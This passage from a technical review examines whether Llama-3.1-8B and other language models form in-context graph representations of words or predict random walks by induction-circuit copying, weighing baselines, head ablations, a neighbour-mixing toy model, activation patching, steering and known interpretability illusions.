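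The other reason is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be higher than a typical one.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that its activation for one picture might be compared with the other model's activation for an unrelated caption. They repeated the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers. If $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

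$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes about 0.14.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before it, the CKA score had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the corrected scores did not rise systematically with model size. For a second measure, the correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. This measure counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, and about 1% would match by chance. More capable language models therefore seem to match vision models more closely in which inputs are near each other, but not in the distances between inputs.

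Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that overlap between neighbours is among the weaker kinds of agreement, while the original hypothesis claims one of the strongest. Gröger and colleagues also see their result as refining the hypothesis, not refuting it. Their proofs concern the similarity of two sets of activations, which is narrower than Landau and Keren's description of them as being about accidental correlations between activations and "target properties". Still, anyone who searches many layers for a match to a grid should correct for the search in the same way.

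### Which baselines to run

Each control answers a different objection, so passing one doesn't make up for skipping another.

| Possible source of the pattern | Baseline | Result that would undermine the claim | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe | Train the same probe on random labels that allow the same shortcut, and test it on unseen words | It does about as well on the random labels | The probe does more than memorise |
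| The input or the architecture | Repeat the analysis with random weights in the layers and the original token vectors | The random network gives a similar result | Training contributed to the pattern |
| PCA | Plot comparable data that lack the proposed structure, and project new prompts onto the old components | The same shape appears without the structure, or vanishes on new prompts | The shape depends on the activations and is repeatable |
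| Averaging | Repeat the measurement on single activations | The structure exists only in the averages | Individual activations have the structure |
| Chance and searching | Shuffle the labels many times and repeat every step, including the choice of layer | Shuffled data often match as well | The match is better than chance |

For a plot of class means, a researcher can first check how much of the variance the two components explain. Sixteen unrelated vectors of equal length vary about equally along fifteen directions, so any two of these directions explain about 13% of the variance. The researcher can then assign the words to random positions on the graph and recompute a measure such as Dirichlet energy in the full space. If the real placement doesn't give a lower energy than nearly all of the random ones, the researcher may be imagining the resemblance between the plot and the graph.

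Word order needs its own control. If activations drift slowly over a prompt, words that occur around the same time will have similar average activations. When the prompt is a walk on a graph, these words are also close on the graph. Park and colleagues built their ring prompts from separate random pairs of neighbours instead, which removes most of this effect.

PCA alone probably didn't create the word grid. Applied to random vectors for the sixteen words, it gives a shapeless cloud, and Ransome found nearly the same plane in ten repeats, with the same words in the same places. The averaging is a more serious concern because single activations form clusters.

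A decoding result that passes every relevant control still meets only the information standard. Controls that use random labels or random weights don't test whether the feature matters for the task or whether the model could read it in that format. A probe's score would be the same even if no later layer used the feature.

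## Looking for a simpler mechanism: copying and the mixing of neighbours

The word grid could pass every check on the measurement and still play no part in predicting the next word. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi argues that the model does the graph-tracing task by copying, and that half of this mechanism produces the grid as a side effect. The evidence for copying is stronger than the evidence that the grid is only a side effect.

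### Recalling word pairs is enough

Suppose a walk has reached "apple" for the tenth time, and the next word was "bird" after six of the nine earlier visits and "house" after the other three. An induction circuit that copies in proportion to these counts gives "bird" a probability of 2/3 and "house" 1/3. Every step of the walk goes to a neighbour, so both words are correct and the model gets a perfect score. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes such a circuit, which it calls a *statistical induction head*.

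This circuit needs no information about the rest of the grid. It also doesn't depend on what the words mean, as *What Survives the Reset* (2026) notes, so it doesn't matter that "apple" and "bird" are unrelated. A 1,400-word walk contains plenty of pairs to copy, since each of the grid's 48 possible steps, counting both directions, occurs about 29 times.

So copying could solve the task, but that doesn't show that Llama-3.1-8B solves it this way.

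### Removing the heads

Arditi ranked all 1,024 attention heads in the model by how strongly they behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens, and again by how strongly they behaved like previous-token heads. Arditi then set the outputs of the top heads in each ranking to zero while the model read 16 walks, one from each starting word.

| Heads removed | Accuracy with a long prompt |
|---|---|
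| None | About 0.90 |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 |

The last row is an average over four random sets, none of which included the top 32 heads of either kind. Ransome repeated the removal of the top 32 previous-token heads and got 0.28, compared with the score of about 0.19 expected from guessing.

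These large effects are strong evidence that the model relies heavily on induction circuits here. But the conference abstract of *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* claims that these circuits can "fully" explain the model's performance, and the ablations don't establish that. With the top 32 induction heads ablated, accuracy was still about twice the chance level, and it kept rising as the prompt grew. Weaker induction heads may have taken over, or the model may have a second method. The random heads are also a fairly weak control, because many heads may do little on any task. The top induction heads probably have other functions too, since Yin and Steinhardt found that heads with high induction scores also tend to score fairly high as function-vector heads.

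Without the top 32 previous-token heads, by contrast, accuracy levelled off as the prompt grew longer. This makes sense if those heads supply the "comes after A" tags that all the induction heads need.

The two ablations also affected the picture of the grid differently. Removing the top 32 induction heads left it intact, while removing the top 32 previous-token heads disrupted it. Ransome wrongly reports that removing the induction heads destroyed both the picture and the model's performance. That result would have fitted the idea that the model predicts by using the grid. But the picture survived while accuracy fell by more than half, so having the grid in its activations is not enough for the model to predict well.

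That still doesn't show that the grid is unused. If induction heads were the components that read the grid, removing them would also lower accuracy and leave the grid in place. Removing previous-token heads doesn't settle the question either, because a map built by those heads would disappear along with the copying.

### How mixing produces a grid

If copying does most of the work, why is there a grid at all? Arditi's answer starts from what a previous-token head adds at each position. Let $e_i$ be the vector for word $i$, and let $P$ be the matrix the head applies to what it copies. Leaving out everything else in the model, the activation at position $t$ is

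$$x_t = e_{w_t} + P e_{w_{t-1}}.$$

Now average this over all the positions where word $i$ occurs. The first term is always $e_i$. The second is an average over the words that came just before, which are always neighbours of $i$ on the grid. On a long walk, each neighbour comes before $i$ equally often. The walk visits an inner word twice as often as a corner word, but it also has twice as many ways to leave, and the two effects cancel. If the head copies vectors unchanged, so that $P$ drops out, the average is

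$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. In other words, each word's vector gains the average of its neighbours' vectors.

A ring of four words, A–B–C–D and back to A, shows what this does. Give the words perpendicular vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ of length 1, so that every pair starts at a squared distance of 2. After mixing,

$$\tilde a = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d), \qquad \tilde b = b + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+c), \qquad \tilde c = c + \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d), \qquad \tilde d = d + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+c).$$

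The difference between two neighbours and the difference between two opposite words are then

$$\tilde a - \tilde b = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b - c + d), \qquad \tilde a - \tilde c = a - c.$$

Neighbours are now a squared distance of 1 apart, closer than before, while opposite words are still a squared distance of 2 apart. The lines A–C and B–D have the same midpoint and cross at right angles, so the four points form a square with the words in ring order. This arrangement has the lowest possible share of Dirichlet energy for this ring, and a single round of averaging produced it without any search for a good layout.

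The square appears because mixing removes one kind of variation. Before mixing, the four points vary equally in three directions. In one of these, neighbours always have opposite signs, so mixing cancels the variation completely, giving $\tilde a - \tilde b + \tilde c - \tilde d = 0$. The two remaining directions run along the sides of the square.

The same calculation for the 4-by-4 grid shows that one round of mixing lowers the share of squared distance between neighbours from 0.20 to about 0.11, more than half of the way to the minimum of about 0.04. Arditi tried mixing on sixteen random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. PCA showed a shapeless cloud before mixing and a clear 4-by-4 grid afterwards.

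This result contradicts Kowalyshyn and colleagues' prediction that no coherent graph structure should appear in the residual stream if induction were the whole explanation. They also argue that when a prompt mixes walks on a grid and a ring over the same words, induction would produce a single blend, not the two separable patterns they found. That doesn't clearly follow, because mixing would add the average of a word's grid neighbours to the average of its ring neighbours, and a sum of two parts can sometimes be separated again. Running the toy model on mixed walks would show whether PCA can separate the two parts, but they don't report such a test.

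### What the toy model leaves out

Arditi acknowledges two problems with this explanation. The first is that a real attention head can't copy a vector unchanged. In this model, the matrix $P$ can preserve at most 128 independent directions out of 4,096.

Suppose that $P$ keeps the length of each copied vector but turns it perpendicular to all four of the original ones. In the ring, the squared distance between neighbours is then 2 + 1 = 3. Opposite words have the same neighbours, so their copied parts cancel when we subtract one word's vector from the other's, and their squared distance remains 2. Neighbours would therefore end up farther apart than opposite words. Mixing produces the right picture only if the copied vectors overlap enough with the words' own vectors. Keeping the copied vectors separate from the words' own vectors is also useful, because an induction head has to distinguish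 "this word is A" from "the word before this one was A".

Arditi's plot of single activations provides some evidence that the copied part overlaps with the words' own vectors. The plot shows the last 200 positions of a walk in the same plane as the averages. When "math" came after "plane", its activation tended to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane", and other pairs behaved similarly. If the copied part were perpendicular to the words' own vectors, the activations would not shift towards the preceding word's average.

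The second problem is that previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many hundreds of words. Park and colleagues always averaged over the most recent 50 tokens of each prompt, so their pictures can't have become clearer because the averages contained more data. According to the toy model, the pictures at 200 and 1,400 tokens should have been equally clear, so something in the activations must have changed as the prompt grew.

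### Smoothing over context and layers

Arditi points to *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) for a fuller account of the timing. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original experiment. A "low-frequency" pattern over the words is a smooth one, meaning that its values change little from one neighbour to the next.

Yang and colleagues study a simplified transformer in which each layer splits its attention among four targets: earlier occurrences of the current word, occurrences of its neighbours, all words, and the first token of the text. They require attention to the neighbours to be proportional to how often each has occurred. They assume this attention pattern and don't try to explain how a model comes to have it.

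Their first theorem is about the length of the prompt. Suppose that at some layer, the activations for each word $x$ settle towards a fixed vector $z_x$ as the text gets longer. Then they also settle after the next attention step, towards

$$z'_x = \rho_A z_x + \rho_B\,\frac{\sum_{y \in N(x)} \pi_y z_y}{\sum_{y \in N(x)} \pi_y} + \text{a part that is the same for every word},$$

where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the shares of attention that go to the word itself and to its neighbours, and $\pi_y$ is how often the walk visits $y$. The common part makes no difference to a PCA plot. At position $k$, the remaining error is at most about $1/\sqrt{k}$ times a factor that grows slowly with the length of the text.

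This is Arditi's formula with adjustable weights, except that more frequent neighbours count for more. Yang and colleagues think this is why the grid in the pictures is squeezed at its edges.

The second theorem is about depth. If averaging over neighbours multiplies a pattern by $\lambda$, then one layer multiplies it by $\rho_A + \rho_B\lambda$. Smoother patterns have a higher $\lambda$, so they shrink more slowly. For example, suppose $\rho_A = \rho_B = 0.5$, and compare a smooth pattern with $\lambda = 0.8$ to a rougher one with $\lambda = 0.3$. Each layer multiplies the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.65, so if they start out equal, the smooth one is about 26 times as large after ten layers. The smoothest patterns are also the ones that make the graph appear in a PCA plot. Yang and colleagues prove that these patterns come to dominate completely as first the length of the text and then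 the number of layers grow without limit, provided that the steps between attention layers don't favour rough patterns too much.

This accounts for the falling Dirichlet energy without any search for the right structure. The energy falls because the rough patterns fade, and it doesn't reach zero because the smooth ones remain. After rescaling each layer's activations to the same overall size, Yang and colleagues found that total energy in Llama-3.1-8B fell from layer to layer while the energy of the two smoothest patterns rose. They conclude that falling energy is a consequence of the process and not its cause, which substantially revises the energy-minimisation hypothesis.

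The theory fills only part of the gap in Arditi's explanation. It predicts that the activations gradually become steadier as the prompt grows, with the $1/\sqrt{k}$ term shrinking by a factor of about 2.6 between positions 200 and 1,400, but the theorems don't give the length at which a grid should become visible. They also assume heads that already attend to a word's neighbours, so they don't cover how that attention develops. Early in a prompt, the model has seen few examples of which words are neighbours, so the grid may appear late because this attention takes time to become reliable.

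The theorems don't cover previous-token heads either, even though removing these heads broke up the grid. At any one position, such a head puts nearly all of its attention on a single neighbour, whereas Yang and colleagues require attention to be spread over all the neighbours. Their theory predicts that all occurrences of a word converge on one vector, but in Arditi's plot, made near the end of a 1,400-word walk, they still form separate clusters depending on the preceding word. In the real model, previous-token heads may well mix in one neighbour at a time while other heads average over many earlier positions.

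Yang and colleagues compared their assumptions with real attention. More than 72% of the attention weight in Llama-3.1-8B went to the same word, a neighbour or the first token. Even attention spread evenly over a long walk on the 4-by-4 grid would put about 28% of its weight on the same word or a neighbour, and attention to the first token gives no information about the graph. The comparison also counts a previous-token head as attending to neighbours, and it doesn't check whether the attention is spread as the theorems require.

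They also tested the prediction that the model should be robust to noise. Each step of the walk had a 1% chance of jumping to a random word. As the prompt grew, the model stopped predicting invalid steps, although the prompt still contained them. This result fits the theory and copying equally well. Any particular wrong word follows "apple" far less often than its real neighbours do, so a circuit that copies the most frequent successors would also leave it out.

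### Do the memorisation curves rule out copying?

The mismatch with Park and colleagues' memorisation curves rules out only a mechanism that copies perfectly. An induction circuit could still improve gradually with each example, because attention weights must sum to one and heads often put a lot of weight on the first token.

Suppose the first token attracts as much attention as ten matching positions, and that other positions attract almost none. After $m$ earlier visits to the current word, the share of attention that goes to correct successors is

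$$\frac{m}{m+10}.$$

This is 9% after one visit, 50% after ten and 90% after ninety. Ninety visits to each word take roughly 1,400 words on a sixteen-word grid. If the predictions follow the attention, accuracy will be well below both memorisation curves for most of the prompt. It will also rise slowly at first and then faster when plotted against the logarithm of prompt length, the shape Park and colleagues observed.

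The number ten is made up, so this isn't evidence that the model works this way. That would require fitting a curve of this kind to the measured accuracy on several graphs.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues make a different argument, from the shape of the accuracy curves. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, and found that the model needed a longer prompt to become accurate on the grid when more of the text came from the ring. They say copying can't explain this, but a prompt with more of the ring in it has fewer grid steps to copy, so a copying model would show at least some of the same delay. They also found that the model started with a stronger bias against the grid than against the ring. They take this as a sign that it penalises complex structures, since listing the grid's links takes 96 bits and listing the ring's takes 64. But this evidence is a single comparison between two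 graphs, which also differ in how many neighbours each word has.

A better way to rule out copying is to use a task in which the right answer never followed the current word in the prompt, as Hosseini and colleagues did with their hidden grid. The model succeeded at that task, which is a reason not to extend the copying explanation to every task of this kind. Its success doesn't refute Arditi's claim, which covers only walks on the 4-by-4 grid of words.

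### Two claims in one word

Calling the grid a "by-product" can mean that the *closeness* of neighbouring words in the activations does nothing for the model, or that the *information* that brings them close does nothing. Arditi's account supports the first claim but contradicts the second.

When "math" comes right after "plane", the tag "comes after plane" at that position lets an induction head predict "math" once the walk returns to "plane". The tag is a necessary step in the copying, not a by-product of it. Every word recurs many times in a long walk, so nearly every tag contributes to some later prediction.

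The grid appears when someone averages many of these activations. The induction head matches "plane" with individual tags, so copying doesn't depend on whether the averages for "math" and "plane" are close together. In the perpendicular ring, for example, a head that wrote its tags in separate directions would support copying at least as well, but the averages for neighbours would be farther apart than those for opposite words.

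This affects how to interpret any experiment that damages the directions in which the grid appears. If the tags lie partly in those directions, removing those directions will make the model's predictions worse even if nothing in the model uses the grid as a whole. Ransome's finding that removing them lowers accuracy is therefore evidence that the model uses the information, but not necessarily that it uses the closeness.

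The model could still use the grid, even if it arises in this way. A later head that attends to many earlier occurrences of "math" would compute something close to their average, and other components could then use the position of that average. Arditi's experiments don't rule this out, because removing previous-token heads removes both the tags and the grid. The conference abstract is suitably cautious, saying only that the reorganisation "may be a byproduct". Settling the question would require an experiment that changes how close the words are to one another but leaves the tags intact.

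## Intervening to see whether the model uses the pattern

Researchers can change a model's activations partway through a run and see how its predictions change. These interventions show that the model uses some information in the directions where the word grid appears. They have not yet shown that it uses the grid as a map, mainly because most of them would have the same effect on a model that only copies.

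### Three kinds of intervention

To *ablate a subspace*, a researcher removes the differences between activations along certain directions. If $P$ projects onto those directions and $\bar h$ is the average activation over all the words, the new activation is

$$h' = h - P(h - \bar h).$$

On the word grid, removing the subspace moves all sixteen words to the same point in the grid's plane and leaves their other differences alone. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something in that subspace. The control is to remove another subspace with the same number of dimensions, ideally one whose removal changes the activations by the same amount. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the reverse test, keeping only the subspace to see whether it is enough by itself.

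*Activation patching* copies an activation from a source run into a target run on a different prompt. The researcher can copy the whole vector or only the part in a subspace:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + P(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}).$$

If the model uses the copied pattern, the output should change to whatever the source prompt implies. One control writes the same vector at an irrelevant position, and another writes a random vector of the same length at the right position.

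*Steering* adds a multiple of a fixed vector $v$ to an activation $h$, giving $h' = h + mv$. The vector is usually the difference between the average activations for two kinds of prompt. The usual control is a random vector of the same length. Varying the strength $m$ also helps, including to negative values, which should have the opposite effect.

### Removing the grid

Ransome ablated the subspace that contains the grid. The grid's plane varied slightly from run to run, so Ransome took the top two principal components from each of ten runs with the same words in the same places, and applied PCA to those twenty directions. Three directions explained 93.3% of their variation. Ransome removed these three while Llama-3.1-8B read ten walks of 1,500 words, with and without the model's 32 strongest previous-token heads.

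| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| A random three-dimensional subspace | 89.7% |
| The grid subspace | 69.5% |
| 32 previous-token heads | 28% |
| The heads and the grid subspace | 20% |

Guessing would score 18.8%. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the previous-token heads help the model, not just a by-product.

The drop of 20 points is good evidence that the model uses something in the subspace, but removing a random subspace is a weak control. On average, a random three-dimensional subspace contains 3/4,096 of a vector's squared length, or 0.07%, so removing it changes almost nothing. The grid subspace contains the directions along which the words' averages differ most, and removing it could also damage the tags used for copying. A fairer control would remove the subspace found when the same words are arranged differently. Ransome found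 that rearranging the words gives a barely related subspace, so this control would remove a similar kind of information about the words without removing this particular grid.

The last two rows of the table also suggest that the subspace contains more than the grid. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi found that removing those 32 heads disrupts the grid. Removing the subspace as well still eliminated about 8 of the remaining 9 points of accuracy above chance. Little of the grid was left by then, so much of this drop probably came from losing something else, such as differences between the words' own vectors.

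The effect of rearranging the words also limits how the model could use a map. If the plane changes with every arrangement, a component with fixed weights can't have learned to read grid coordinates from it. An attention head could still compare activations with one another, so the model might use how close two words are without using their coordinates.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) used a better-matched control on a harder task, naming the word two steps to the right. They trained a probe to find a few directions that reveal which words are neighbours, removed those directions, and repeated this 20 times, because later layers can restore information that a single removal leaves behind. For the control, they removed random directions, changing each activation by the same amount as in the main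 experiment. Removing the graph directions generally hurt performance more, especially when the prompt included worked demonstrations from other graphs. They describe the model's use of the graph as partial and note that their control doesn't rule out damage to other information relevant to the task.

### Belief curves

A different approach starts from how predictions change with the length of the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat examples in the prompt as evidence for a hypothesis, and steering as a change in how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. If $p$ is the model's degree of belief, $N$ the number of examples and $m$ the steering strength, they propose

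$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m.$$

Here $b$ is the initial bias, and $\alpha$ makes each new example count for less than the one before. With the made-up values $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds. If steering adds 2 to the right-hand side, the model needs only 4.

They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 examples of answers that a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist would give. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. But "belief" here is a quantity inferred from the model's answers. The formula doesn't specify what computes it, and copying could be part of the mechanism.

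Kowalyshyn and colleagues adapt the formula to prompts that mix walks on a 4-by-4 grid with walks on a sixteen-word ring. (They describe Bigelow's team as finding that Bayesian updating and induction circuits both contribute. The "dual nature" in that paper's title actually refers to prompting and steering, and its main experiments don't test induction circuits.) For each graph $k$, they predict an accuracy of

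$$\hat p_k = p_{0,k} + (q_k - p_{0,k})\,\sigma\!\left(b_k + \gamma_k N_k^{1-\alpha_k}\right), \qquad b_k = b_0 - \lambda C_k,$$

where $N_k$ is the amount of text from that graph, $p_{0,k}$ and $q_k$ are the accuracies before and after learning, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. $C_k$ is the graph's complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to list its links. Their evidence for a bias against complex graphs is that the fitted $\lambda$ was positive.

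But the formula fits the two graphs' starting biases with two free parameters, $b_0$ and $\lambda$, so it can match any pair of biases exactly. A positive $\lambda$ means only that the grid's bias was lower. In one condition, the fitting procedure also pushed $b_0$ to the lowest value allowed, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues acknowledge may have distorted their estimate of $\lambda$.

The S-shape isn't distinctive either. The curve from the simple copying model has the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of $n$, the number of earlier visits to a word:

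$$\frac{n}{n+10} = \sigma(\ln n - \ln 10).$$

### Two graphs in one set of activations

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also base their case against induction on two separable patterns they found in mixed prompts. When half of the text came from each graph, the patterns lay in perpendicular subspaces. But principal components are always perpendicular, so the angle between the patterns is no evidence of separate structures.

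Mixing in the preceding word's vector can also produce two such pictures. Suppose five words have perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the two graphs are the rings A–B–C–D–E and A–C–E–B–D. The preceding word comes from the first ring 60% of the time and from the second 40%. After one round of mixing, the first two principal components show the words in the first ring's order and account for about 65% of the variation. The third and fourth show the second ring's order and account for the other 35%. They would show that order even if the prompt had contained only the first ring.

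This example is unusually simple because every pair of words is linked in one of the rings. For a grid and a ring over sixteen words, mixing might separate the two graphs or blend them, depending on how their links overlap. Kowalyshyn and colleagues haven't measured how closely each subspace matches its graph, but they list this as a next step. Until someone measures this for both the real activations and simulated mixing, the two pictures are only weak evidence against copying.

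Their energy measurements don't support the claim that the structure grows either. In the prompts where the ring became visible, their normalised Dirichlet energy, which should fall as structure forms, rose from 0.785 with little text to 0.828 (± 0.076) at 1,400 tokens. The increase is smaller than the uncertainty, but there is no sign of the fall implied by their statement that the geometry and the improvement in accuracy "move together". On this measure, sixteen unrelated vectors of equal length on a ring would score about 1.07, and one full round of mixing would reduce that to 0.40. Neighbours were therefore somewhat closer than chance, but no closer in long prompts than in short ones.

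### Changing the last activation

For their patching experiment, Kowalyshyn and colleagues made 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended on the same word. They copied the activation at the last word from the source prompt into the target prompt and let the remaining layers run. Let $\Delta$ be the average score of the word's neighbours on the source graph minus the average score of its neighbours on the target graph. The effect of the patch is

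$$E = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the model's preference switches completely to the source graph. They also calculated a contrast for "held-out" neighbours, meaning neighbours on the source graph whose link with the last word had never appeared in the target prompt.

| Patch after layer | Effect | Contrast for held-out neighbours |
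|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.0 |

A patch at layer 30 of 32 would have a large effect whether the model had worked out the answer with a map or by copying. The model computes its prediction from the last word's activation, which by that layer contains nearly everything that determines the next word, so the patch largely transfers the answer. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in later layers the angles between activations come to reflect how similar the next-word predictions are.

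The held-out neighbours don't solve this problem. Their links were missing from the target prompt, but the source prompt could contain them many times. An induction circuit could have copied the answer in the source run, and the patch would have carried it into the target run. Copying may also explain why the effect is smaller at layer 16, since the later heads can still copy from the target prompt.

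A better test would leave a link out of both prompts. If neither walk steps between "sand" and one of its grid neighbours, and patching still makes that neighbour more likely after "sand", copying exact pairs can't be the explanation. Hosseini and colleagues left pairs out of their prompts in a similar way but didn't intervene on the activations. Patching earlier positions would also help, because the activations there are less likely to contain a finished answer. Matsutani and colleagues intervened on earlier positions in their ablations, changing the words in the walk rather than the final position.

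Kowalyshyn and colleagues also tried steering. They subtracted the average last-word activation in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts, and added the difference to the model's activations on new ring prompts.

| Strength $m$ | Grid-minus-ring vector | Random vector of equal length | Vector from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
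| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |

At strength 5, the vector closed 45% of the gap between the ring and grid preferences, while the random vector did almost nothing. This is good evidence that the direction matters. But strength 5 is five times the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. At strength 1, which matches that difference, steering closed only about 9% of the gap. The control with shuffled labels is also less informative than it looks, because two randomly mixed groups have nearly the same average. Unless rescaled, the vector between those averages is very short and would do little in any direction.

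It's also unclear what the vector means. Adding the same vector after every word has roughly the same direct effect on the scores each time, whereas a map should raise the scores of different neighbours after different words. If the words keep their places across prompts, a vector that only made inner words more likely would produce some of the shift, because inner words have more neighbours on the grid than on the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that held-out links were much harder to influence by steering.

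They conclude that induction circuits and genuine inference about structure work in parallel. That may well be right, and the head ablations are compatible with a second mechanism. But copying alone might produce all of these experimental results, so the case for the second mechanism is still weak.

### Steering along a curved surface

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether the shape of the pattern matters. They gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on a 5-by-5 grid and on a 9-by-9 cylinder, averaged the last-word activations for each position, and fitted a smooth curved surface through the averages. They then moved the activation from one position to another, either along the surface or in a straight line.

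Moving the activations along the surface made the predictions pass through the intermediate positions in order, while moving them in a straight line tended to make the predictions jump from the start to the end. Along the surface, the predictions could also move vertically on the grid with little sideways effect, and vice versa. Distances along the surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between the model's predicted probabilities, measured along a similar surface. For straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder.

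Following the curved path is more informative than adding a large vector, because the path stays near activations that the model produces. It shows that nearby points on the surface lead to similar predictions. But the team worked at the last word and layer 28, so the surface may mainly reflect predictions that earlier layers have already computed. Words that are close on the grid often share neighbours and therefore need similar predictions, even in a model that makes those predictions by copying.

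### Giving the days of the week a new order

In *Context is King*, David and Fomin (2026) used prompts that contradicted what the model learned in training. The prompts declared a new order for the days of the week and asked questions such as which day comes one step after Monday. In Gemma-31B, distances between the activations for the days correlated at 0.87 with the declared order and −0.03 with the normal one. Park and colleagues had found that the calendar order still dominated the main components when the model learned a new ring from examples. The difference may be due to David and Fomin's explicit rule, their larger model, or their measuring activations at the last token before the answer.

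To test whether the model used the new order, David and Fomin replaced the activation for the day in the question with the activation for another day. If the question was about Monday and the replacement came from Friday, Gemma-31B answered with the day after Friday in that order. This happened in all 84 tests with the new order. With the normal calendar in the prompt, the same kind of replacement always gave the normal successor. A random vector of the same length gave the new successor about 14% of the time, which is chance.

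This is strong evidence that the model reads the day's identity from that activation and applies the order given in the prompt. But because the prompt lists the days in their new order, a model could find "Friday" in the list and copy the next item, much as an induction circuit would, so the result isn't evidence that the model finds the successor by its place on a circle. David and Fomin say that the result rules out a "lookup", which is true of a fixed table in the weights but not of a lookup in the prompt. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the geometric direction itself produces the effect.

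Longer steps give mixed evidence. When the models had to immediately answer questions about one to six steps, Gemma-31B was right 57% of the time and Qwen-27B 44%. Both were almost always right when they worked through the order one step at a time, as one would expect if they looked up each successor in turn. But for questions Gemma-31B could answer directly, changing the activation of the step number from, say, 2 to 4 always changed the answer to match. This suggests Gemma-31B can compute more than the next item, though not necessarily from a circular map.

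The clean result appeared only in the larger models. Llama-3.1-8B, which most of the word-grid experiments used, barely formed the declared order. How the larger models handle a declared order is therefore weak evidence of how Llama-3.1-8B handles a random walk.

### How a successful intervention can mislead

Patching a subspace can change the output as predicted even when the model doesn't normally use that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that returns its input. For input $x$, the network computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and then an output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The third value passes the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero.

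If we now patch from a run with input 3 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two values, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. The patch uses a difference in the first value, which the network ignores, to change the second value, which is normally constant. The result therefore makes it look as though this direction stores the input when it does not.

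They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. After a text such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average, although patching the whole layer didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with an effect of 141% before and 128% after. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

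This illusion is less of a worry for the word grid. It arises most easily inside MLP layers and when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect on the output. Researchers studying the grid have mostly used the residual stream, and have chosen directions by how the activations vary. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own patching on similar grounds. Still, the safest check is to repeat an intervention with the ineffective part of the direction removed.

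Interventions can also create activations that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1), both on the edge of the disc, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They found unnatural activations with three common methods, including patching along a difference between averages. Some of these changes are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others can set off computations that don't normally happen and still give the output the researcher expected.

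Park and colleagues' experiment, which moved a word to another place on the grid, has this problem to some degree. Only two or three components came from the other word, so the new activation was a mix of "apple" and "sand". We therefore can't be sure how much those components contribute when the model reads an ordinary walk.

The method researchers use to choose what to intervene on can even perform the computation they attribute to the model. In *causal abstraction*, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm and looks for parts of the network that correspond to its variables. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if swapping the activations of those parts between runs always changes the output as swapping the variables' values would. Researchers often train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that transforms the activations so that each variable corresponds to its own part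 of the result.

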